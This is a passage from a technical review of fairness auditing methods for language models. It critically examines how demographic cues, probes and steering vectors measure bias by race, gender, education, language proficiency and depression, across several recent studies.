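Researchers should also run this test on raw scores, because rounding can itself create interactions, and turning a probe's score into the label "rich" or "poor" is an extreme form of rounding. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial answers to a questionnaire scale, their method gave false positives in 20 per cent of datasets instead of the intended 5 per cent.

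### Four ways of signalling the same race

All these tests need a way to decide who belongs to which group. Experiments on language models usually define the group by a cue, such as a typically Black name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau and colleagues and first released in January 2026, tested whether the choice of cue matters.

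They signalled the user's race in four ways: a first name in the chatbot's memory, an explicit label such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation by a real user of that race, or a translation of the request into African American English. They added these cues to requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each request, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across requests.

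| Comparison | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Two sets of earlier conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.7 |
| African American English and other cues | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different cues, same race | 0.66 |
| Same cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |

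In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that, in this kind of table, different methods of measuring the same trait should agree more closely than one method does across different traits. Here the reverse is true, because a Black name and a White name change the answers in nearly the same way, while a Black name and a Black user's earlier conversation change them in noticeably different ways.

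Much of this pattern may come from the line that introduces every name, rather than from race. The line says that the chatbot remembers the user's name, and it may change the answers whatever the name is. Results from different name lists support this explanation. GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black for 35.6 per cent of the Black names on one list and only 8.6 per cent on another, yet the shifts in answers were almost identical across lists.

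The correlation of 0.66 is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the shifts for Black users under one cue correlated just as strongly with the shifts for White users under another, the agreement between cues would reflect some general effect of adding information about the user. To isolate the effect of race, researchers could subtract the shift for White users from the shift for Black users on each request, then correlate these differences between cues.

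The direction of the racial gap is easier to interpret because it already compares Black with White users. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of them, at least one cue implied better outcomes for Black users and another implied worse outcomes, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Cues also conflicted in this way for gender in eight of the nine combinations. An audit using only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. The majority can be wrong, just as it would be if three of five probes were biased.

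Dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations. This comparison was less fair than the others because the White users' requests were the originals, without any cue, so any effect of rewriting a request counted as an effect of race. Rewriting seems to have had a large effect on OLMo's answers, which differed more between the two dialects than any other model's, even though OLMo never predicted that a user writing African American English was Black.

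### Names compared with explicit labels

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six cues to a user's identity on seven models, using ten identities, each defined by a gender, race or age group. They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a chat, produced differences in only one combination. Explicit labels in the user's own message produced them in 20, and real earlier conversations in nine. The differences from real conversations exactly matched those from any other cue in only two of the nine.

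Yet the results for different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations are high because they compare the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. For example, a surgeon will be told to ask for more money than a cashier whatever the cue. The correlations therefore don't show whether the cues agree about the much smaller gap between men and women. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by first subtracting the answer given without a cue.

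A model may also respond differently to an explicit label than to an indirect cue. GPT-5 refused more than 98 per cent of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When its memory mentioned only which sport the user played, it gave advice that matched stereotypes of the gender associated with that sport. A researcher who used only explicit labels would have concluded that GPT-5 doesn't stereotype its users' careers.

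In role-play, explicit labels instead produced stronger stereotypes than names did. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to speak as members of 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. They introduced each persona by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a label ("a Hispanic woman") or a structured description ("a person of gender 'female'"). When given names, the models used fewer words that set a group apart from White or male personas, and their self-descriptions were more varied.

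The largest contrast was in the language of the self-descriptions. When English prompts asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions were not in English, but all of them were in English when the prompts used Hispanic surnames in the same format.

Lutz and colleagues recommend names as a promising way to reduce stereotyping, but names may reduce it only because they convey the group more weakly than labels do. Two of their results fit this explanation. In OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched survey answers best, names brought the persona's opinions no closer to those of real group members than labels did, and labels did slightly better in an interview format. The models also associated some surnames common among Black Americans with France, describing one persona, Mr. Jeanbaptiste, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

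### Choosing a cue to define the groups

A test that uses names can miss a probe's bias if the names only weakly signal race to the model. Suppose an education probe's score drops by one logit whenever the model represents the user as Black, but Black names produce that representation 10 per cent of the time and White names never do. The average gap between Black and White names will be only 0.1 logits, and a researcher might call the probe unbiased. Dividing the gap by the share of Black names that produced the representation would recover the full logit, but only if names affect the score through the model's representation of race and in no other way.

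Names carry information about social class as well as race, so an education probe may score two names differently because people with those names differ in average schooling. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by having every user state the same level of education.

Names also differ in whether they enter the model as one token or several. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Among fairly common names, 64.8 per cent of those associated with White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 per cent of those associated with Black women.

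This difference can affect what researchers measure inside a model. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names split into several tokens, matching them on race, gender, length and frequency. Within these pairs, the models' activations still favoured different adjectives in settings such as hiring and lending. The split may have caused this, but so may differences in the contexts where the names appeared during training. Either way, an education probe could give Black women's names different scores for reasons that have little to do with what the model associates with Black women. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens would remove part of the problem.

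A test of invariance based on one cue supports a conclusion only about that cue, because each cue has its own side effects. Meredith's definition implies this, since it applies to one way of dividing people into groups. People with distinctively Black names, people who write African American English and people who describe themselves as Black are overlapping populations, and a probe could be invariant for one and biased for another.

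A claim about Black users in general therefore needs data from people who reported their own race and wrote their own messages. But probes such as Neplenbroek and colleagues' pick up very little information from real conversations, and such a noisy measure would make small differences in loading between groups hard to detect.

Artificial cues are more useful for finding out why a probe is biased. Researchers could vary the cue to race while keeping the user's stated education the same, then estimate the racial gap in the education probe's score for each cue. If names, labels and dialect all lowered the score of Black users with a master's degree, the model's representation of race would be a likely cause. If only dialect lowered it, the probe would more likely be treating certain grammatical forms as signs of less schooling, and the obvious next step would be to retrain it on text from educated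 speakers of that dialect.

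## Whether one steering vector has the same effect in every group

The same steering vector may not have the same effect in every group. For example, steering towards "college-educated" might make the answers much more technical for men but only slightly more technical for women. Comparing the groups' baselines and slopes over several steering strengths would detect this. No published study seems to have made this comparison for user attributes, but several recent ones include parts of it.

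### Steering towards a gender in credit decisions

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested whether language models rely on gender or race when they make decisions about people. They extracted a gender vector from sentences by ChatGPT that describe people in stereotypically masculine or feminine terms. For the race vector, they used texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, including tweets and instructions to chatbots. Because the gender sentences are in the third person, the gender vector may represent the gender of a person being discussed. This is suitable for testing decisions about a loan application, but changing how a chatbot represents its user's gender might need a different vector.

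For each text, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to one group (such as "female") than to the other ("male"). They subtracted the average activation for texts that the model associated with neither group, weighted the remaining activations by these scores, and took the difference between texts associated with one group and texts associated with the other. The vector therefore depends on the model's associations, regardless of how the texts were labeled.

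Before steering, they moved each activation to a neutral position along the vector:

h′ = h − [u·(h − h₀)]u + λv

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, h₀ is the average neutral activation, and λ is the strength. Setting λ = 0 gives the reset suggested earlier as a better way to steer towards an unknown gender. Cyberey and colleagues varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and scaled v so that this range matched the range of the model's own scores. They measured sensitivity as the slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes at these 11 strengths.

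They applied the method to four tasks: verdicts and sentences for defendants, credit ratings for 1,000 German loan applicants, university admissions, and medical exam questions. For comparison, they also changed the person's gender, race, dialect or name in the text. The models showed little gender or racial bias in admissions and medicine under either method, so steering doesn't reveal bias in every task.

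In the credit task, changing the applicant from a man to a woman lowered Llama 3.1 8B's probability of "bad credit" by 0.7 percentage points, while steering towards "female" lowered it by 5.1 points per unit of λ. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests can miss a model's dependence on gender.

The two figures aren't on the same scale, though. The range from the masculine end to the feminine end is two units of λ, so the steering effect over the whole range is about 10 points. Stating a gender in the text may move the activations over only a small part of that range. The steering effect could then be larger just because steering moves the activations further.

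A test with first names gives some support to the steering result. Cyberey and colleagues found a 4.3-point gap in Llama's ratings between names that almost only women have and names that almost only men have. The gap fell to 1.3 points when they included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex. This drop is large for a small change in how gendered the names are, so the most gendered names may also differ in something else, such as age or ethnicity.

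Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed how the model used other information. For each variable, such as credit history, they computed the share of the variation in ratings that it explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect a side effect that is the same for every applicant. If steering towards "female" also made the model treat every applicant as slightly richer, savings would still explain the same share of the variation.

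### Whether a dialect vector measures race

In the criminal cases, the only evidence was something the defendant had said in one of the two dialects. Cyberey and colleagues compared the effects of changing the dialect, stating the defendant's race and steering with the dialect vector. They also extracted a second race vector from texts that people wrote both as themselves and while posing as a member of another race. The table gives the effects on the conviction rate in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants. The steering effects are per unit of λ.

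| Model | Dialect in the text | Stated race | Dialect vector | Racial-identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B (a legal model) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Telling the models that a defendant was Black made them convict less often, but steering towards "Black" made them convict more often. If the vector simply represented the defendant's race, these effects should have the same sign. Developers may have trained the models not to discriminate when someone's race is stated, causing them to overcorrect, while the vector captures associations that this training left in place. Alternatively, the vector may capture something that varies with dialect, such as informality or social class.

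Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two vectors agree better than the two kinds of text do. This only partly supports the claim that the vectors measure race, because people who pose as members of another race may well imitate its dialect. The vectors also disagree in Saul, where one has four times the effect of the other, although they come from different layers and have different scales. In the admissions task, Llama's race effect was −0.15 points with one vector and +0.25 points with the other, even though the vectors had a cosine of 0.84. Both effects are close to zero, so the change of sign matters less than the disagreement in Saul.

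The dialect vector represents whatever changed the model's prediction of race in these texts, which isn't strictly dialect. The model's associations determined the weights, and Cyberey and colleagues report many sentences that the model associated with a different group from the one on the label.

Cyberey and colleagues gave the models first names and measured where the activations fell along the gender vector. The positions correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of women among people with each name. They could run the same check on the race vector, using surnames typical of Black and White Americans in otherwise identical mainstream English. This would show whether the vector responds to race when the dialect stays the same.

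This study also comes closest to comparing steering between groups. Cyberey and colleagues plotted conviction rates against λ separately for speakers of the two dialects, and the rates rose with λ for both. They didn't compare the two slopes.

Because of the reset, every text has the same position along the race vector at λ = 0. If the model still convicts speakers of one dialect more often, that gap must come from something the vector doesn't capture. Comparing this gap with the one in the unsteered model would show how much of the ordinary effect of dialect passes through the vector.

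### Suppressing demographic cues in film recommendations

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* used steering to remove the influence of a cue. For each of nine groups, GPT-4o wrote 50 conversations in which a user hints at their race, gender or age, each paired with a neutral version on the same topic. Each conversation ended with a request for five films, and five models answered.

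The measure of how much a cue changed a model's activations is

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

where A is the activation at the last token and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The study averaged s over ten layers, which it chose separately for each model and group. To choose them, it copied the cued conversation's activations into the neutral one, a layer at a time, and checked which layers brought the next-word probabilities closest to those of the cued conversation.

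Cues that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the films in all five models, while cues that the user was White did not significantly change them in any. For Black cues, s correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the rise in the share of films that GPT-4o labelled as associated with Black culture. The highest correlation was 0.87, between s and how much the films' plots changed in response to Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. For White cues, the corresponding correlation was never above 0.34.

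These correlations don't show that the same amount of internal change in the models has different effects for different groups. A correlation depends on how much the cues vary in strength, so it can be low in one group even if the slope is the same. The chosen layers also differ between groups, so s isn't quite the same measure for Black and White cues. Because s is only a length, it counts any change in the activations, including changes caused by a cue's topic rather than by what the cue implies about the user.

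The quality of the outcome labels also differs by attribute. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels for 93 per cent of films on race, 83 per cent on gender and 63 per cent on age. Noisier labels would weaken the correlations for age even if age cues affected the models as strongly as race and gender cues. The disagreements on race were all about whether a film, such as a European period drama, counted as White.

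To suppress a cue, the study averaged the changes in activation for race, gender or age into a single direction u, then applied

h′ = h − α(u·h)u

With α = 1, this deletes the component along u. The study also tried larger values, up to α = 5, which does more than remove a cue because it reverses the component and makes it four times as large.

The study tested suppression in three models, using conversations that combined two kinds of cue. Even with the best strength chosen for each case, the targeted stereotypes fell significantly in only seven of 18 cases: three of six for race, three of six for gender and one of six for age. In Mistral 7B, suppressing gender removed 0.85 stereotyped films from a list of five. Most of that effect came from overshooting, because deleting the gender component removed only about 0.05 films. Suppressing race had no such effect in Mistral 7B, but it removed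 up to 0.65 films in Qwen3 8B.

An ordinary instruction sometimes worked better than steering. Telling Llama to ignore the user's gender or age reduced the share of stereotyped films by 5 to 8 percentage points, while suppressing the corresponding direction raised it slightly. In Mistral, the instruction often had the opposite of the intended effect.

The suppression results are broken down by attribute and model, but not by group within an attribute. The same race direction could remove most of the effect of Black cues but little of the effect of Asian cues, and the average wouldn't show the difference. This could happen if the model's representations of Black and Asian users differ from neutral in different directions.

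The study reports one comparison between groups, but it uses cues in the text rather than steering. In Llama, using Black instead of White cues raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed female, but by only 10 points when the user seemed male. With race as the target attribute and gender as the grouping attribute, this resembles a difference in slopes. Only 12 of 405 such comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of those were in Mistral or Qwen3 8B.

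### Steering that moves the probe but not the behaviour

Speech recognition has a clear outcome for testing steering, because researchers can count the words a model gets wrong. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) trained probes for sex, age and accent on three speech models, then steered recordings from groups with higher error rates towards groups with lower ones.

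These are the four cases they followed most closely. The third column gives the share of recordings that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group, before and after steering.

| Model | Steering | Assigned to target group | Change in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | −0.24 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | +0.12 |
| HuBERT | Teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | −0.44 |
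| HuBERT | Spanish to English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | −0.68 |

In Whisper and Wav2Vec2, the probe classified nearly every steered recording of a man as female. Errors fell slightly in Whisper and rose slightly in Wav2Vec2, though the rise could be due to chance. The largest improvement came with the smallest change in the probe's reading, but that case had only 36 recordings.

The improvement in Whisper amounts to 31 per cent of the gap between men and women, but the percentage is that high only because the original gap was 0.76 points. The improvements in HuBERT closed 4 to 8 per cent of much larger gaps. Bourrel and colleagues also chose these cases, and 18 others, after trying many settings, which makes the gains look larger and more reliable than they would in a fresh test.

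A change in the probe's score is weak evidence that steering affects the model's output, because adding a vector shifts the score at that layer even if later layers ignore the change. Suppose a speech model represents the pitch of a voice in two places, and later layers use only one of them to recognise words. Both representations differ between men and women, so a probe for gender can learn to read the unused one. Steering along that representation would then change the probe's reading from "male" to "female" without changing the transcript.

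Later layers can also undo the shift that steering produces. In Wav2Vec2, the probe at the last layer assigned 39.7 per cent of recordings to the target group without steering and 40.6 per cent with it. Even a shift that lasts to the final layer may reduce errors only slightly. In Whisper, steering raised the share assigned to the target group at the last layer from 5 to 97 per cent, but errors fell by only a quarter of a point.

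*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that a probe could still read a language model's belief in its upper layers, even though changing the belief there no longer affected the model's recommendation. Earlier layers may already have passed on the information used for the recommendation.

Even an improvement in the transcripts wouldn't show that the model's representation of sex had caused the errors. The vector might happen to reduce the effect of background noise, for example. Testing random vectors of the same length, or vectors computed from shuffled labels, would help rule this out, but Bourrel and colleagues didn't do so systematically.

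The researchers also steered only men's recordings, which had more transcription errors. Without steering women's recordings along the same vector, they can't compare its effect between the sexes. If the vector reduced errors equally for both, it would be a general improvement to the model, and steering everyone would leave the gap unchanged. Steering only men would narrow the gap, but the system would need each speaker's sex before transcribing.

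### Identity that a model represents but hardly uses

*Readable, Faithful, Used* separates three claims about demographic identity in Mistral 7B. Identity is readable if a probe can predict a group's opinions from the activations. It is faithful if groups with similar opinions have similar activations, and used if it affects the model's answers.

The study compared the model's activations with Pew Research Center survey data on 169 American groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. It described a respondent from each group to the model, then correlated the distances between the groups' activations with the distances between their survey answers. After correction for choosing the best of many locations in the network, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined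 by race and religion.

Replacing the whole identity in the prompt hardly changed the answers. On average, the predicted answers moved towards those of the new group by about 0.004, compared with a total model error of 0.37. In one example, younger and older adults differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers shifted by 1.7 points. These figures come from the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, so identity may matter more when the model writes freely.

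To find where identity affects the answers, the study copied activations from one group's prompt into another's at a single layer. At layer 11, this had a clear effect for groups defined by race and political ideology, reproducing 42 per cent of the effect of replacing the identity in the prompt. These groups were among those the model represented less faithfully, and the study concludes that how faithfully a model represents groups doesn't determine how much it uses the representation.

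This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. For age and party, where fidelity was high, the same intervention reproduced 41 per cent of the effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. These two cases therefore differ mostly in statistical certainty. Education and income provide more convincing evidence, because fidelity was high and the study found no clear effect at any layer. But with only 12 pairs of groups for each combination of attributes, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

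The study identified a single attention head, a small component of a layer, whose activations were faithful for every combination of attributes. Copying that head's activations between groups defined by race and religion moved the answers away from those of the new group, and in all 12 pairs it did worse than copying activations from random heads. The effect was tiny, but it shows why researchers should check even the sign of a steering effect in each group.

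When the study's probes predicted the survey answers of a group left out of their training, their error was 22 to 30 per cent lower than that of the model's own answers. For age and party, the average error was 0.211 for the probe and 0.300 for the model. A baseline that averages the other groups' real answers did better than both, with an error of 0.133.

The probe had apparently learned which answers are popular on each question, but little about how groups differ. Within a question, its ranking of the groups correlated with the true ranking at 0.02 to 0.07, although the survey data were reliable enough to allow a correlation above 0.8. The test wasn't especially hard, because when the study left out Asian Hindus, for example, the training data could still include other Asian groups and other Hindu groups.

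### Transluce's decoder and its causal checks

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce measure what a model infers about its user without relying on the user's real attributes. They ask the model a question whose answer depends on the attribute being measured, such as what to wear to a wedding. If the model recommends a dress, it has probably inferred that the user is a woman. They call this inference the model's revealed belief.

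They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about the original model's activations, such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" They tested this decoder on Llama 3.1 8B with real conversations from PRISM, keeping those in which two different questions revealed the same belief about the user's gender. The decoder matched the revealed belief in 73 per cent of conversations and the user's real gender in 61 per cent. It also matched the revealed belief more often than a linear probe trained on users' real gender did. We would expect these results if the decoder measures the model's inference about the user rather than the user's real gender.

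Revealed beliefs have their own biases. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the character was almost always female, regardless of the conversation. In psychometric terms, that question has a shifted intercept. They found two questions about gender without a strong bias like this, but none for the user's other attributes in real conversations, and none for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. So nobody yet has an equally good measure of what the model infers about a user's education from a real conversation.

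Choi and colleagues tested whether a decoder reads something that affects behaviour by adjusting the model's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder named a different attribute. They tried this with one decoder that reads every layer and another that reads only a middle layer. The two read users' attributes about equally well. The adjustments changed the reading in both cases, but the model's behaviour changed along with it only when they used the all-layer decoder. The single-layer result is much like the one in the speech models.

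They also edited parts of the model's internal circuits and found that the decoder predicted how these edits would change the model's behaviour. This is a stronger check because they hadn't chosen the edits to change the decoder's reading and hadn't trained the decoder on such edits.

These steering experiments averaged over at most ten examples for each pair of attribute values, far too few to compare groups. But the method computes a separate change for each conversation, so researchers could measure how large a change it takes to make the model treat men and women as college-educated. If the change had to be larger for women than for men with the same education, the model might have started with a lower estimate of their education, or the same change might have less effect for women.

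### What baselines and slopes by group would add

| Study | Results by group | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberey and colleagues | Conviction rates for speakers of two dialects at 11 strengths | A comparison of the slopes |
| *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* | Effects of race cues for users who seem male or female; suppression by attribute | Suppression for each group |
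| Bourrel and colleagues | Errors in the steered group | The effect of the same vector on the other group |
| *Readable, Faithful, Used* | Effects for six combinations of attributes | Several strengths, and slopes for each group |
| Choi and colleagues | Averages over a few examples for each attribute | Any comparison between groups of users |

The experiments that steered models towards users' stated identities also gave results by group, but the groups were defined only by the attribute being steered.

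A full comparison should again use log odds. Suppose that at λ = 0 a model convicts 50 per cent of speakers of mainstream English and 70 per cent of speakers of African American Language, and that each unit of steering adds 1 to the log odds for both. At λ = 1, the rates are 73 and 86 per cent. The rate rises by 23 percentage points in the first group and 16 in the second, but the slopes in log odds are equal and only the baselines differ, by 0.85.

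Whether the slopes are equal also affects how to correct a gap. If they are, steering everyone by the same amount leaves the gap in log odds at 0.85, and closing it requires a different steering strength for each group. If the slope for speakers of African American Language is 0.5 instead of 1, the gap is 1.35 at λ = −1 and 0.35 at λ = 1. The gap reported by a study that tested only one strength would then depend on which strength it used.

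Cyberey and colleagues' experiment probably has enough data for this comparison, with 500 texts in each dialect and 11 steering strengths. If conviction rates are near 50 per cent and verdicts are independent, the difference in slopes would have a standard error of about 0.06 in log odds, even with only one verdict per text at each strength. Variation between texts would increase the standard error, but a difference of 0.5 should still be easy to detect.

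For education and gender, researchers could run the experiment with and without resetting everyone to the same neutral position along the education vector. Suppose the model gives women simpler answers than equally educated men. If the gap disappears with the reset, it was probably because the model estimated women's education as lower than men's. If the gap remains, the model is probably adjusting its answers to gender in some other way, and correcting its estimate of women's education wouldn't be enough to remove the gap.

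## Language proficiency and depression, where an outside measure exists

Researchers seldom have a reliable record of a chatbot user's education, and conversations generated by a language model may contain that model's stereotypes. Language proficiency and depression are easier to check because an examiner can grade a learner's essay, and a clinical questionnaire can measure someone's symptoms, without using the probe. Researchers can compare people from different groups who have the same grade or questionnaire score, without an anchor.

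The construct in these comparisons is the person's real level, so a bias could come from either the probe or the model's inference.

### Measurement bias in trained models

*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) extends DIF to trained models that estimate psychological traits from text, video or other behaviour. The outside measure, or ground truth, replaces the latent construct. A model is biased if it gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same ground-truth level, or if it is more accurate for one group than another.

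The first condition is ordinary DIF, which researchers can test by regression, as they can when education is known. The second is less convincing as a definition of bias because, as Tay and colleagues themselves warn, a group whose true scores cover a narrower range will show a lower correlation even if the model works the same way for everyone.

They also describe where bias can enter. The ground truth may be biased, people may present themselves differently on a particular platform, or groups may express the same trait in different ways. Software may extract features less reliably for some groups, as when a speech recogniser makes more errors on a dialect. Training can add further bias by giving features weights that suit one group better than another.

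Random error in the outside measure can make a sound probe look biased, even if the error is equally large in both groups. Let ρ be the measure's reliability, the share of its variation within a group that reflects real differences. If the groups' real averages are μ_A and μ_B, an invariant probe with loading λ will show a gap of

λ(1 − ρ)(μ_A − μ_B)

between people with the same measured level. With a loading of 1, a reliability of 0.8 and a real difference of four points, the gap is 0.8 points. This happens because a high score is more likely to be partly luck when it comes from a group with a low average. Selecting pairs of people with equal measured scores doesn't remove the gap, because their real levels still differ on average.

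### Proficiency probes on unseen corpora

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well learners write in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. Each essay had a level on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. They merged C1 and C2 because nearly all the C2 essays came from two corpora.

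They took activations from seven embedding models (0.3 to 8 billion parameters), which turn texts into lists of numbers so that the texts can be compared. They trained three linear probes (linear, ordinal and logistic regression) and two small neural networks at every fifth layer. Their text-only baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

They measured agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa:

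κ = 1 − D/D₀

D is the average squared difference between predicted and official levels, counting A1 as 1, A2 as 2 and so on, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. D₀ is what D would be if the predictions were shuffled at random among the essays. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

In the first test, the probes learned from 80 per cent of the pooled essays and predicted the rest. In the second, they learned from eight corpora and predicted the ninth. These are the kappas, averaged over layers for the probes:

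| Method | Same corpora | Unseen corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Linear regression on E5-Large | 0.588 | 0.446 |
| Linear regression on Qwen3-8B | 0.531 | 0.248 |

On unseen corpora, the average probe's margin over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. (Averaging the seven models' results gives a score of 0.36 instead of 0.379, which would reduce the margin to about 0.02.) Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of particular corpora, such as language and topic, rather than a general representation of proficiency.

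Some combinations of model and probe lost less performance than others, though. For linear regression on E5-Large, the margin over the baseline fell only from 0.142 to 0.110. Some of the 35 combinations would look good by luck, but all five kinds of probe on E5-Large beat the baseline on unseen corpora. On Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, linear regression did worse than counting words and letters.

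### Language, topic or grading

Recognising which corpus an essay came from would have helped a probe in the first test. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average proficiency level is 4.1 in ICLE500, a corpus of English essays by French speakers, and 2.5 in the Italian part of MERLIN, a collection of exam essays. A classifier that gave every essay its corpus's average level, without assessing the writing, would have a kappa of about 0.28 on the pooled essays and zero within any single corpus.

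A probe that uses this clue has a different intercept for each corpus. If the writing explained 40 per cent of the variation in level within each corpus, the most accurate probe would score an ICLE500 essay about one level higher than an Italian essay with the same grade, because it would pull uncertain predictions towards each corpus's average. This bias would improve the probe's measured accuracy on other essays from the same corpora.

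Differences in grading could also lower kappa on an unseen corpus. For the Arabic corpus and one of the English ones, the level is the average of three raters' judgements. For ICLE500, 37 judges compared essays in pairs, and researchers converted the resulting ranking into levels. In one Portuguese corpus, the level comes from the course the learner was attending rather than from a grade for the essay. The Estonian corpus comes with no explanation of how levels were assigned.

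How much grading could matter follows from the formula for kappa. If predictions and grades each have a standard deviation of one level, correlate at r and differ by d levels on average, then

κ = r / (1 + d²/2)

A constant difference of about one level would lower kappa from 0.587 to 0.379 even if the probe ranked the essays as well as before. A difference of half a level would lower it only to 0.52. To explain the whole fall, examiners would have to disagree by a full level in a typical corpus, which seems like a lot.

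The baseline gives a rough idea of how much of the fall is unrelated to the models' activations. Its kappa fell by 25 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the average probe. If the probes had lost only 25 per cent, they would have scored 0.44 on unseen corpora instead of 0.38. Stricter or more lenient grading would lower kappa for both methods. So would a narrower range of levels, because the same errors lower kappa more when the essays are similar in quality. In the Italian corpus, 96 per cent of the essays are at A2 or B1.

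Some of the evidence does suggest a problem with the probes. In the later layers of Qwen3-4B, the linear probes' predictions for unseen corpora spread almost evenly across the levels, and many fell outside the scale. The grades in an unseen corpus can't cause this, because they aren't used to train the probe or make its predictions.

Separating language from topic is harder. Five of the seven languages appear in only one corpus, so leaving out that corpus also leaves out the language. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan mention that Chi and colleagues (2026) reached a kappa of about 0.67 with probes for essay scores on unseen essay questions, but all the essays in that study came from similar American students. A new topic alone may therefore reduce probe performance only to a limited extent. The German and Italian parts of MERLIN could help isolate language, since both consist of standardised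 tests from one institute in Frankfurt.

The groups here are corpora. If their grades are comparable, the result is evidence against scalar invariance between them. It doesn't show whether the loadings differ too, because a wrong intercept, a wrong loading and extra noise all lower kappa. Regressing the raw scores on grade within each unseen corpus would separate these three causes.

### Depression and Facebook posts

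Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared equal numbers of Black and White Americans (868 in total) with similar distributions of age and gender. The participants shared their Facebook status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

Earlier research found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. A meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman suggested that this link was equally present across ages, genders and settings, according to the review *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*. Rai and colleagues found the link among White but not Black participants. They found the same pattern for five of the 23 negative-emotion topics they tested, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider.

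If we treat the use of "I" as an indicator of depression, its loading is positive for White participants and close to zero for Black participants, so metric invariance fails. Black participants used "I" more overall than White participants did, and their use varied about as much, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the near-zero loading. A depression score based only on this cue would be about the same for Black users whether they were well or severely depressed.

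Rai and colleagues then trained separate models for each group to predict PHQ-9 scores and tested them on both groups. Most of their study concerns features of the text, such as word counts, rather than a model's activations. But one set of predictions used the last two layers of BERT, an early language model, which makes it close to a probe. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual scores.

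| Input | Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Text features | Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT activations | White participants | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT activations | Black participants | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Training on Black people's posts didn't improve predictions for Black participants. It made no difference with text features and, if anything, made the predictions worse with BERT. So the problem isn't only that the models had learned from White people's posts. Black people's posts may contain little information about depression that either method can find. Models trained on Black participants predicted White participants' scores better, but this may be chance, because with 434 people in each group, correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 aren't clearly different.

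Unlike the analysis of pronouns, these correlations don't show which level of invariance fails. A lower correlation can come from a smaller loading, noisier posts or a narrower range of depression scores, and correlations provide no evidence about intercepts.

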